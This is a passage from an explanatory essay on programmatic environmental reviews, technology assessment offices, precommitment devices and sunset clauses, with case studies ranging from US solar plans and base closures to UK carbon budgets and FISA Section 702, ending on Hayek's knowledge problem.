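A programmatic review assesses a whole plan or programme before officials decide on its individual projects. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's wider effects to inform public decisions about it. Both can inform an aggregate decision, but neither is one, so a legislature or agency can read the findings and carry on as before.

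### How an American programme review works

Suppose the tortoises in a desert valley need 60 of its 100 square miles, and developers propose 20 solar plants of three square miles each. Reviewers who assessed each plant separately could correctly report that it takes only 3% of the valley. Together, the 20 plants would leave 40 square miles, and the tortoises would die out.

The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. An agency can write an environmental impact statement about one plant or about a programme of 20 plants. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises agencies on the law, described statements about whole programmes in *Effective Use of Programmatic NEPA Reviews* (2014), guidance it has since withdrawn.

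The agency first defines the decision it has to make, such as which parts of a desert to open to solar plants. It asks other agencies and the public what the review should cover, then compares several alternatives, usually including keeping its present policy. After publishing a draft and taking comments, it issues a final statement and a record of decision that explains its choice. The analysis relies more on regional statistics than on fieldwork, and often gives its results as ranges. When the Port of Seattle planned its container terminals, it could not predict how much trade would come, so it assessed the effects of both low and high demand.

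Later reviews of single projects can then rely on the programme statement, a practice called tiering. The Department of Agriculture assessed the risks of its gypsy moth insecticides once, for the whole country, so a review of spraying in one forest can take those findings as given and concentrate on the dose, the number of applications and the people nearby. If a project has no significant effects beyond those in the programme statement, a shorter document may be enough. Under the U.S. Code, an agency can rely on a programme statement for five years unless substantial new information emerges. After five years, it must first check that the analysis is still valid.

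A programme review takes time, and an agency could approve plants one by one in the meantime until there was little left to decide. The council's old rules were meant to prevent this. While a required programme statement was in progress, an agency could take a major action within the programme only if the action was justified independently, had its own impact statement and would not prejudice the final decision.

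Those rules did not help when an agency had no programme. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted the Interior Department to assess coal development across the Northern Great Plains before it allowed more mining there. The Supreme Court held that the department did not have to, because it had proposed no plan for the region. It only had to assess projects together if they were pending at the same time and their effects would combine. But when effects build up one permit at a time over many years, as the losses in Odum's marshes did, there may never be an overall proposal to review.

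Even when agencies write programme statements, the results have often disappointed them. A federal task force reported in 2003 that people saw a "shell game", in which an agency told them an issue was too detailed for the programme review and then might never address it. The task force also found that the most specific statements went out of date fastest. An agency therefore has to choose between a vague statement that contains little about any project and a detailed one that it will soon have to redo.

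### The European Union's version

The European Union's 2001 directive on strategic environmental assessment makes these reviews compulsory for many public plans. It covers plans in fields such as energy, transport, waste and land use if they set the framework for approving later projects. The authority preparing a plan must write an environmental report that compares reasonable alternatives, consult the public and environmental agencies, and take the results into account. When it adopts the plan, it must publish its reasons for choosing that plan over the alternatives, and then monitor the environmental effects. Individual projects may still need their own assessments.

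The directive doesn't require an authority to choose the least harmful plan, but skipping the assessment can have serious consequences. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Flanders should have assessed its general rules on noise and shadow from wind turbines, because those rules shaped permit decisions. The ruling cast doubt on permits based on them, and the Flemish parliament had to pass a law to keep the rules in force.

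It is harder to show that the assessments change what authorities decide. The European Commission's 2017 review of the directive found that assessments could improve plans but had little influence where authorities treated them as a formality. Much of this evidence comes from the officials who ran the assessments, and nobody knows what the plans would have contained without an assessment.

### Solar power on American public land

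The federal Bureau of Land Management controls large areas of western desert. Its 2012 Western Solar Plan, based on a programmatic statement, covered large solar plants in six states, according to the bureau's *Solar Energy Permitting and Program Resources*. The plan put about 285,000 acres into 17 solar energy zones, where developers would get faster permits and other incentives. They could apply to build on another 19 million acres with fewer advantages. The plan closed about 79 million acres to large solar plants, according to Legal Pathways to Deep Decarbonization's *Western Solar Plan*.

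The final plan cut the zones by more than half, from 677,000 acres in the draft. That cut may overstate how much the review mattered, because a commentator for KCET, a Californian broadcaster, suspected that the bureau had included one zone, Iron Mountain, as a bargaining chip. He wrote that the head of the bureau's energy team had told him in 2010 that the zone should never have been on the list. An agency that writes the first draft can include land it expects to give up, and dropping that land later will look like a response to public comments.

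Permitting took half as long inside the zones, according to The Wilderness Society, a conservation group that supported them. Tiering should have this effect, but the zones were also chosen because they had fewer conflicts, so some of those projects would probably have been permitted faster anyway. The bureau permitted about 40 projects with nine gigawatts of capacity under the plan through 2022, according to NRDC's *BLM's Solar Plan* (2024). IEEFA's *Federal Land Agency Lags on Solar Development Approvals Across SW US* (2020) argued that the policy mostly restricted solar power when it should have encouraged it.

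In December 2024 the Bureau of Land Management adopted a new solar plan for 11 states. According to the bureau, the plan opened more than 31 million acres to applications, mostly within 15 miles of transmission lines, and also allowed plants on previously disturbed land farther away. The Wilderness Society noted that officials expected solar plants to need only about 700,000 acres by 2045, or roughly 2% of the available land. Officials did not make that forecast a limit, so the plan set where developers could apply to build but left the total acreage to later decisions on individual plants.

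Those later decisions also let a new administration change course. From July 2025 the Interior Department sent every decision on wind and solar projects to the Secretary's office for final review, according to the federal Permitting Dashboard. In October the bureau dropped its programmatic review of Esmeralda 7, a group of seven neighbouring solar projects in Nevada. An official told E&E News that the bureau and the companies had made the decision together. The bureau told Utility Dive that the companies could now submit individual proposals, which would let it analyse the effects more effectively. Separate reviews may analyse each site better, but they are more likely to miss the projects' combined effects.

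### The Supreme Court narrows the question

Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new lines, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A federal appeals court rejected the statement because it included too little analysis of the additional drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway could cause.

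The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none in May 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, it held that the board did not have to assess projects "separate in time or place" from the railway, and that judges should defer to agencies on what a statement covers. In the opinion, which the law firm Rieders Travis reprinted, Justice Kavanaugh called the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". He had some reason to worry about delay, because the board had approved the railway in December 2021 and construction had still not begun.

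But the ruling makes it easier for combined effects to go unreviewed. The board can study only the railway, and the officials who approve each oil well can study only that well. The American College of Environmental Lawyers pointed out that the opinion does not stop an agency from looking further, but the College also expected far fewer impact statements. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result but thought it followed from earlier cases. Fredrikson, another law firm, expected lower courts to disagree about how much had changed.

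The executive branch went further. In September 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality told agencies that they needed to consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In January 2026 it finalised the removal of all the binding regulations it had issued under the act since 1978. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), it argued that it probably had no authority to issue them once President Trump had revoked the order they were based on. Agencies now mainly follow their own procedures, as Pillsbury explained. The law still lets them write programme statements and rely on them later, but the council's general limits on what they can approve while preparing those statements are gone.

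### The Office of Technology Assessment

A programme review starts with an agency's plan, but new technologies often spread without one, as firms and households buy them. Legislators may not know what to ask about these technologies, and Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to help. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised the Office, and committees requested its studies. Its staff worked with outside experts and interest groups, and usually set out several policy options without recommending one. It produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to genetic engineering.

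One of these concerned lie detectors. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraph tests more on government employees, and a House committee asked the office whether the tests worked. The office reviewed the research and found some evidence that polygraphs could help investigate specific crimes, but very little that they were valid for screening employees. In the field studies of criminal cases it examined, the tests on average identified 86% of guilty people and wrongly classed 19% of innocent people as deceptive.

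Those figures would be disastrous for screening. If a company tested 1,000 employees, of whom 50 were thieves, it would catch 43 thieves and accuse about 180 innocent people, who would make up four out of five of the accused. An employer who tests one suspect at a time would not easily notice this, because he rarely finds out which dismissed employees were telling the truth.

In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants and employees. Supporters of the ban cited the office's study, but campaigns by unions and civil liberties groups also influenced Congress. The law exempted federal, state and local governments, although Congress had no evidence that polygraphs worked better on civil servants.

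Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut what Congress spent on itself, and the office closed in September 1995. It cost only about $20 million a year, but it was easier to abolish than a larger agency. Critics said it duplicated work done elsewhere and that its reports, which could take two years, often arrived too late. Some conservatives also remembered a 1984 paper that had cast doubt on Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The office had avoided taking sides to keep the trust of both parties, which may have left few politicians willing to fight for it.

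The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. In April 2025 it published an assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment. The office found that the technology could use a great deal of energy and water, but developers disclosed too little for anyone to estimate how much. One of its policy options was to encourage better reporting. Advisers who cannot require companies to provide data may therefore be unable to describe the total. Reviewers of AI adoption would also have to decide which total to measure.

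### Experts, politicians and citizens

European parliaments took up the American idea in the 1980s and kept it after Congress closed its office. They have tried several ways of organising the work.

| Body | Started | Who chooses the topics | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) | 1990 | The parliament's research committee | Staff of a research institute |
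| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) | 1989 | A board of politicians and outside experts | Its own advisers and visiting researchers |
| European Parliament's science and technology panel (STOA) | 1987 | Members of the parliament | Mostly outside researchers |
| Danish Board of Technology | 1986 | Its own board | Citizens, with help from experts |

Expert staff can work quickly when the question is narrow. TAB, which usually writes long reports, completed a study of ChatGPT in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released it. POST specialises in short briefings for members of both houses, and published two on AI in mental healthcare in January 2025. Such briefings can improve the questions a committee asks a minister, but it is seldom possible to trace a law to one.

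A panel of politicians has a more direct route to a vote, because its members can take a study into their own debates. In 2016 STOA, one such panel, published a study of the ethics of robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The next year the European Parliament cited the study in a resolution and asked the Commission to propose rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The Parliament had acted on the study, but it cannot pass such a law by itself.

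The Danish board's best-known method was the consensus conference. About 15 citizens with no special knowledge of a subject spent two weekends learning about it and deciding what to ask. They then questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a joint report for parliament and the press. After the first conference, on genetic engineering in 1987, parliament excluded work on animals from a new biotechnology research programme. A later panel opposed the general use of radiation to preserve food, and parliament allowed it only for dried spices.

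These are unusually clear examples of influence, and they came from citizens who had considered the whole technology, whereas a shopper would have decided only whether to buy one irradiated chicken. But 15 volunteers cannot represent a country, and the politicians may already have shared the citizens' doubts. Despite these results, the Danish government ended the board's regular funding in 2011, and the board continued as a private foundation that had to find money for each project.

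### The Collingridge dilemma

Critics complained that the American office reported too late, but an earlier report might have contained much less information. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms have built factories and households have changed their habits, so changing the technology is slow and expensive.

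In its old rules, the council tried to find a moment between the two. The rules called for a statement on a federal programme for a new technology before investment was "likely to determine subsequent development or restrict later alternatives", a passage quoted in *Role and Use of Broad Action EISs and EAs in Fulfilling NEPA*. That moment is hard to recognise as it passes, because each investment may commit the country only slightly further.

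Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies that are cheap to change and whose faults show up quickly. Suppose a new technology has a 60% chance of being safe and worth $50 million to a town, and a 40% chance of doing $100 million of harm. If the town can never remove it, the expected loss is $10 million, and the town should refuse it. If the town can discover the harm early and withdraw at a total cost of $20 million, the expected gain is $22 million. Trying it is worthwhile as long as a failed trial costs less than $75 million. Reviewers who cannot predict the harm may still be able to estimate how hard the technology would be to remove.

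This reply works less well when the small decisions make removal difficult. A town can cancel its own contract, but it cannot easily reverse the choices of thousands of households that have sold their old equipment. Legislators can schedule a law for reconsideration, but that does not make the technology any easier to remove by then.

Another response is to influence the design while it is still changing. Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment, which brings users and other affected people into discussions with developers from an early stage. These discussions can catch problems that engineers overlooked, but developers have little reason to accept a change that benefits outsiders and costs them money. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in 2010 that the dilemma also exaggerates how little people know early on. Developers usually have a purpose in mind, which people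 can judge before anyone knows all the consequences. This helps more with weapons than with cars, because carmakers did not intend to produce smog.

Governments can also control a technology after it has come into wide use. American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and by the 1970s almost every car depended on it. The government then required new cars to run on unleaded petrol, reduced the lead in other petrol, and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Regulators succeeded partly because a substitute existed and new cars gradually replaced old ones, but by then people had breathed in lead for decades.

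### When advice changes a decision

Advice has had its clearest effects when politicians or officials were about to make a decision and had more than one realistic option. The Danish parliament, for example, was setting up its research programme, and the Bureau of Land Management needed a plan before it could offer its zones to developers. Advice has much less effect when a total grows without anyone deciding on it, because nobody has to respond to the advice.

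A legislature can get more from advisers by committing itself to decide after hearing from them. The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to propose a legal limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period, and Parliament must approve the limit. An independent committee first recommends a figure, and ministers who choose a different one have to publish their reasons. The first six limits broadly followed the committee's advice. The committee has had less success with the policies needed to stay within them, and has repeatedly warned that the government's policies on matters such as home heating fell short of what the later limits required.

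## Precommitment and sunset clauses

The British ministers who took office in 2024 inherited emissions limits that earlier parliaments had set for years up to 2037. Such a limit is a precommitment, a decision that makes a later choice impossible or difficult. Legislators who worry more about being wrong than about being overruled can add a sunset clause, which ends a law or body on a set date unless they renew it.

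Precommitment makes an aggregate decision harder to change, while a sunset clause forces it to be reconsidered. For example, a county might vote to keep 1,000 acres of marsh but let its council approve exceptions, which could gradually weaken the limit, as variances can weaken zoning. The county could prevent this by requiring a referendum for every exception, but that would also make it harder to correct a limit that was too strict. Or it could let the limit expire after ten years, so that the council had to decide again how much marsh to keep. That would remove a bad limit, but developers could also wait for a good one to expire.

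### Ulysses and his crew

The social theorist Jon Elster used Ulysses as his main example of precommitment. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast before they came within earshot. Verbeek (2007) presents Elster's definition, under which people commit themselves when an action they take now removes options they would otherwise have later. In *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster wrote that people do this to guard against passion, changes in their preferences and time-inconsistency, which is a tendency to abandon a plan when the time comes to act, even without new information. They can remove an option, make it more expensive, delay it or avoid finding out that it exists.

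Many writers have described constitutions as a people's way of binding itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Elster came to doubt this. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credited the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He added that Ulysses had also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

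His correction matters for any limit that is hard to change. A majority that requires a two-thirds vote to alter its cap mostly restricts the next majority, which never agreed to the requirement. Such a rule is easier to justify when the people voting for it do not yet know whom it will hurt.

### Closing bases as a package

Closing an unneeded military base saves a little money for taxpayers everywhere, but one district may lose its largest employer. Suppose a legislature has one member for each of 100 districts, and 60 of the districts contain a base the army no longer needs. Each base costs taxpayers $100 million a year, or $1 million per district, and brings $40 million a year to the district around it. Closing a single base therefore costs its district a net $39 million a year, so the 60 members vote together to keep all the bases open. If all 60 bases closed, each of those districts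 would lose $40 million a year but save $60 million. Every member should therefore prefer closing all the bases to keeping them all, even though each of the 60 has good reason to defend her own.

From 1977, legal restrictions made it hard for American presidents to close major military bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019). In 1988 Congress authorised a commission to draw up a list of closures that legislators had to accept or reject as a whole. The Secretary of Defense appointed its members, and critics complained that partisanship had influenced the choice of bases. A 1990 law therefore had the president appoint new commissions, with the Senate's consent, for rounds in 1991, 1993 and 1995, as the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* recounts.

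In the 1995 round, the Pentagon proposed a list of base closures and the commission revised it. The president could send the list back once, but neither he nor Congress could amend it. After he forwarded it, the list gained the force of law unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting it within 45 days. A member could vote against the closures to please her district without stopping them.

The commissions used their own judgment, adding 35 bases to the Pentagon's list in 1991, 72 in 1993 and 36 in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service. The first four commissions recommended closing 98 major bases and hundreds of smaller installations. In *Military Base Closures*, Lockwood (2002) put the number of major bases at 97 and reported that the government had finished work at all 451 affected sites on schedule by the end of fiscal 2001. The Pentagon estimated net savings of about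 $15.5 billion.

When members approved the process in 1990, few could be sure whether later lists would include their own bases, so they were partly binding themselves by accepting a risk to their own districts. Once a list appeared, members whose bases were not on it could outvote those whose bases were, and the process became a way for a majority to bind a minority, much as Seip would have expected.

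It also depended on temporary authority. Congress allowed a fifth round in 2005, and the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the list. The Government Accountability Office later found that the round's upfront costs had risen from a planned $21 billion to about $35 billion. The authority expired in April 2006, and by 2019 Congress had not authorised another round.

### Britain's carbon budgets

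The Climate Change Act requires the British government to stay within five-year emissions limits, known as carbon budgets. Ministers must set each budget about 12 years before it starts and publish plans for meeting it. Most of those ministers will have left office by the time it takes effect, so they are binding their successors.

Britain met its first three budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and is well on track to meet the fourth, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). Emissions in 2025 were 50% below their 1990 level. The 2008 recession and the pandemic also reduced emissions, so the budgets may not have caused the whole fall. A government can also meet a loose limit without changing much, and Parliament set the fourth and fifth budgets before it adopted the goal of net zero emissions by 2050. The committee warns that the country must now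 cut emissions by more than either budget requires to reach that goal.

The sixth budget, for 2033 to 2037, will be harder to meet. The committee judged that credible plans, or plans with only some risks, covered about three-fifths of the cuts the budget requires. The government also relies on a rapid increase in engineered removals, which take carbon dioxide out of the air, but has given little detail on how it will achieve this.

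A government that exceeds a budget pays no fine. It must explain the failure to Parliament and propose ways to make up the excess in later periods, which leaves much of that work to its successors. A government can also borrow up to 1% of the next budget, or ask Parliament to change a budget if circumstances have changed significantly.

So far, the Act has had its clearest legal effect before any breach. Campaign groups challenged the government's climate plans in the High Court, which ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the plans did not meet the Act's requirements, and ministers had to write new ones. Judges could require a lawful plan but not a more ambitious one, and the plan published in October 2025 projected slower cuts in emissions from road transport and buildings than its predecessor had.

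### The American deficit targets of 1985

In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which was meant to eliminate the federal deficit by 1991. If the forecast deficit for a year was too far above that year's target, automatic spending cuts would make up the difference. The Supreme Court struck down part of the mechanism in 1986 because it gave executive power to an official whom Congress could remove. Congress repaired the mechanism in 1987 but also relaxed the targets.

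| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $172 billion | | $221 billion |
| 1987 | $144 billion | | $150 billion |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion | $155 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion | $153 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion | $221 billion |
| 1991 | $0 | $64 billion | $269 billion |

The law applied to the forecast deficit, so officials could satisfy it with optimistic economic assumptions. Congress could also shift costs between years, as when it moved a military payday into the next fiscal year. And legislators do not fully control the deficit. A recession raises it even if they approve no new spending, so the law required the deepest cuts when they would do the most economic damage.

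In 1990, faced with enormous automatic cuts, Congress replaced the deficit targets with rules on what legislators actually decide. The rules capped annual appropriations and required Congress to pay for new tax cuts and benefits.

Base closures hurt a minority of districts, and the majority had little reason to stop the closures. Automatic budget cuts threatened programmes that almost every member of Congress cared about, and a simple majority could change the law with the president's agreement. A penalty that falls on the people able to repeal it must be severe enough to influence them but mild enough that they will let it take effect.

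### A promise by one competitor

A company's precommitment is weaker still, because it does not bind the company's rivals. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, promised in 2023 to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep up, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

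Suppose two companies are about to release equally risky models. If both pause for six months, neither loses customers to the other. If only one pauses, it loses $5 billion in sales, and the public still faces the risk from its rival's model. In Hauser's experiment, exempting two of five players from a vote had a similar effect.

Such a pledge is easy to make because the dangerous models do not exist yet. It becomes harder to keep as those models get closer, and the company can rewrite it. This helps explain why Anthropic changed its policy, but the new condition has a weakness. If every developer adopted it, none would have to pause in a close race, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners, because none would have a significant lead.

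A company could instead promise to pause if its main rivals did too. It would then risk much less by keeping its word, but somebody would have to check that the others had stopped. A law would not depend on developers' promises, but it would apply only to developers within its jurisdiction.

### How an expiry date changes a law

A permanent law continues until legislators repeal it, while a temporary law ends unless they renew it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argued that this change of default matters a great deal because passing anything through a legislature is so hard. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. By 2004 opponents only had to prevent a renewal, rather than find enough votes for repeal, and the ban lapsed.

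A sunset clause on a cap likewise helps people who want no cap. Relatedly, Jason Oh concludes from his model in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one ended.

The idea is at least as old as the US Constitution, which forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that legislators would therefore have to "deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot", and that the opposition could use the occasion to warn the public. Gersen found this plausible but not obviously right, since legislators might examine a renewal less carefully than a new law.

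He also compared how much work the two kinds of law require. Suppose a permanent law takes 100 days to negotiate, while a temporary one takes 60 days each time because less is at stake. If legislators count work as 10% less burdensome for each year they can put it off, renewing the law every three years forever is equivalent to 221 days of work, but renewing it every ten years is equivalent to only 92. Supporters of a permanent law must also defend it against repeal, whereas opponents of a temporary law with two years left may simply wait for it to expire. Gersen concluded that neither kind inherently requires more work, but that a temporary law leaves more of the work to future legislators.

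In his view, temporary laws suit newly recognised dangers, where the first decision is likely to be wrong and legislators will know more when the law comes up for renewal. Kysar (2011) disagreed, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses do not tend to give legislators better information, that they make it harder for people to plan, and that they let legislators extract more from interest groups. For example, a company that wants to keep a tax break has to lobby for it again each time it is about to expire.

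### The American state sunset laws

In 1976 Colorado became the first state to pass a general sunset law, under which public bodies would close unless legislators renewed them after a review. By 1982, 36 states had some form of sunset law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. In a 2001 survey of 45 states, 32 said they had tried sunset reviews, but half of those had since ended them, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). South Carolina stopped in 1998 after finding that reviews cost far more than the state gained by closing programmes.

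Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted only five states that had repealed their sunset laws and three that never had one. Their count of states with sunset laws is broader because it includes states that only attach expiry dates to particular laws and states that review agencies irregularly.

In the 11 states that Baugus and Bose examined, legislators ended 21% of the boards and laws under sunset review. Most of these were in Ohio, which reviews many small committees, and without Ohio the figure was about 11%. Some abolished boards also had their work transferred elsewhere. Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and gave its work to a committee of the state nursing board.

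Texas has one of the most established systems. The Texas Sunset Commission, made up of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, considers reports from its staff and makes recommendations to the legislature. It has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. These led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright, about one for every 14 reviews, and to abolish another 54 while transferring or merging their work. The commission credits itself with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue. But Jonathan Waller's comparison of states, cited by Baugus and Bose, found no statistically significant difference in spending between those with sunset laws and those without.

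Texas sunset reviews may be more useful for changing agencies than for closing them. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted about 80% of the Sunset Commission's recommendations. In 2024–25, nine of the 12 bodies under review did not face abolition (Texas Sunset Commission, 2025).

### Surveillance powers and the ten-day extension

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also collect messages Americans send to those foreigners, and can search them later. Congress created the power in 2008 with an expiry date, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Critics wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, but none of the renewals required one.

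In April 2026 Congress could not agree on a longer renewal of the surveillance power, so it extended the power for ten days (Guariglia 2026, *Keep Pushing*). A member who would vote against three more years of surveillance might accept ten more days to avoid a sudden lapse. When the ten days are over, she faces the same choice again. Enough of these extensions could keep the programme running for three years without a majority ever voting for a three-year renewal.

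The House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April to renew Section 702 until 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 on 5 June against considering the bill. Attempts at another temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Section 702 lapsed in June. The dispute was partly over an appointment, as Democrats had come out against an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026).

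The lapse has changed little so far, because existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the collection of foreign communications had not declined substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a prompt renewal so that internet companies would not refuse to cooperate.

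Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reported that the administration wanted a renewal before January 2027, because Democrats were due to take control of Congress then and were likely to demand stronger warrant requirements. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports the surveillance power, said the only way to renew it in 2026 was to attach it to a larger bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups objected, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. If the renewal were part of the annual defence bill, members could reject it only by voting against the whole bill.

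### Keeping renewal from becoming routine

State legislatures had ended 271 boards and agencies through sunset reviews by 1982, but only 54 more by January 1989. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* attributes this kind of decline to early reviews clearing a backlog of low-value agencies, and to the surviving agencies learning how to get through a review. The think tank also reports that adopting sunset laws was associated with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years. That is implausibly large for a review procedure, and the estimate shrinks when the researchers exclude poorly matched states.

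One recommendation for sunset clauses is that legislators require an affirmative vote for each renewal, rather than allow automatic extensions, and stagger reviews over several years, because a legislature can give serious attention to only a few at once. Alabama's legislature tried to review so many agencies that it could not evaluate them properly.

A renewal should also have its own bill, so that members vote on the renewal itself rather than on the defence budget. A ban on repeated short extensions would prevent another run of ten-day decisions, but legislators could repeal the ban when they needed more time. The ban would work better if expiry merely restored the previous rules, because legislators could then tolerate a lapse. If expiry would close every hospital in a state, they will renew the hospital law regardless of a review's findings.

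The Climate Change Act avoids a deadline of this kind by requiring ministers to propose a new carbon budget every five years while the budgets already in law stay in force. The county with the marsh could similarly require its council to vote on the total every ten years, keep the old total in force until a new one passed, and require a referendum for any exception between votes. Developers could argue for a lower total at each vote but would gain nothing by blocking it.

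## The objection that planners lack the knowledge to set a total

A county council that votes every ten years on how many acres of marsh to keep can't easily find out the facts it needs to choose well, such as what each landowner would build on a filled plot and how much the people who fish the creeks would miss them. The knowledge problem is the objection that these facts are dispersed among so many people that no planner can gather them.

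1. To set a good total, a planner must know what it would cost people to stay within it and how much they want the thing it limits.
2. These facts are local, they keep changing, and people cannot put some of them into words.
3. Prices and local trial and error make use of such facts, and a central decision cannot.
4. Totals that somebody decides will therefore tend to be worse than totals that emerge from many separate choices.

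Premises 1 to 3 come mainly from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The political scientist James Scott and the writer Jane Jacobs added evidence for premise 2 from forests and city streets. Another political scientist, Charles Lindblom, defended the trial and error in premise 3. Hayek came closest to the conclusion but allowed large exceptions, and Scott disowned it.

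### What the person on the spot knows

Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge. But a shipper earns his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which of her machines is idle this week. A statistician who tried to collect such facts for a planning board would have to lump together things whose differences in location and quality may determine what ought to be done. A survey might list two plots as an acre of marsh each, though crabs breed in one and the other has been dry since a road cut it off from the creek.

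Prices let people act on facts they never learn. When a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and tin users don't need to know why. Canners who can easily switch to glass do so, and the others pay more for tin. Each draws on knowledge of his own business, and together they use less tin without anyone choosing the new total.

### Forests and city streets

Prussian and Saxon foresters of the late eighteenth century wanted to know how much timber they could cut each year. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how assistants walked side by side through a sample plot and marked every tree with a nail whose colour indicated the tree's size. They then counted the trees by subtracting the leftover nails from the number they started with. Foresters used such counts to build tables that let them predict a forest's yield from an office.

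Foresters then made the forest fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted trees of the same age in straight rows, most of them Norway spruce. Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old mixed forest had given them. The first crop of spruce, which could take 80 years to mature, was a huge commercial success, but the second grew much less well. A forester whom Scott quotes put the loss at 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first crop had apparently been living off soil that the mixed forest had built up.

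Scott thought that social engineering ends in disaster when four conditions hold: officials simplify a society to count and manage it, they have too much faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian state forces the plan through, and the population is too weak to resist. His examples include Soviet collectivisation and the forced villages of Tanzania. A county that votes on its marshes has elections, courts and landowners who can fight the plan, so at least the last two conditions are missing. *A review of seeing like a state in six tweets*, on the Progress Forum, compares Scott's list to an account of wildfires that lists a committed arsonist as one factor alongside dry brush, and argues that Scott's book should have been primarily a critique of authoritarianism.

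That reply is fair for collectivisation, but the spruce failed because foresters measured only timber, and an elected parliament or a timber company could have made the same mistake. Scott insisted that he was not arguing against all planning or for Hayek's markets, because large firms also simplify the world wherever that is profitable.

In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), Jacobs criticised density limits, which planners still set. She describes telephoning a Boston planner about the North End, an old and crowded district. He called it the worst slum in the city because it had far more homes per acre than his training allowed, yet by his own figures its rates of delinquency, disease and infant mortality were among the lowest in Boston. Residents had been repairing the buildings largely with their own money and skills, because banks would not lend there. A density cap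 based on planning textbooks would have ruled out a neighbourhood that was doing well.

But Jacobs also saw that unplanned decisions could harm a street. When a street becomes popular, she observed, the most profitable kind of business, such as restaurants, buys out the others until the street loses the variety that drew people to it. Each new restaurant is still a sensible investment for its owner. One of her remedies was zoning that restricts how much of a street a single use can take over, which is a limit on an aggregate.

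### Small steps as a method

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, thought it unworkable for officials facing complex problems to rank every value at stake, list every possible policy and work out which one scores highest. For an official responsible for inflation, the list would have to include abolishing prices. Real officials compare a few policies close to the present one, and Lindblom wanted them to do so openly. They predict the results from what earlier small steps did, and they expect to repeat the process endlessly. They can choose between a policy with slightly more unemployment and one with slightly more inflation without settling in the abstract whether stable prices matter more than jobs, and people who disagree about values can still agree on the policy.

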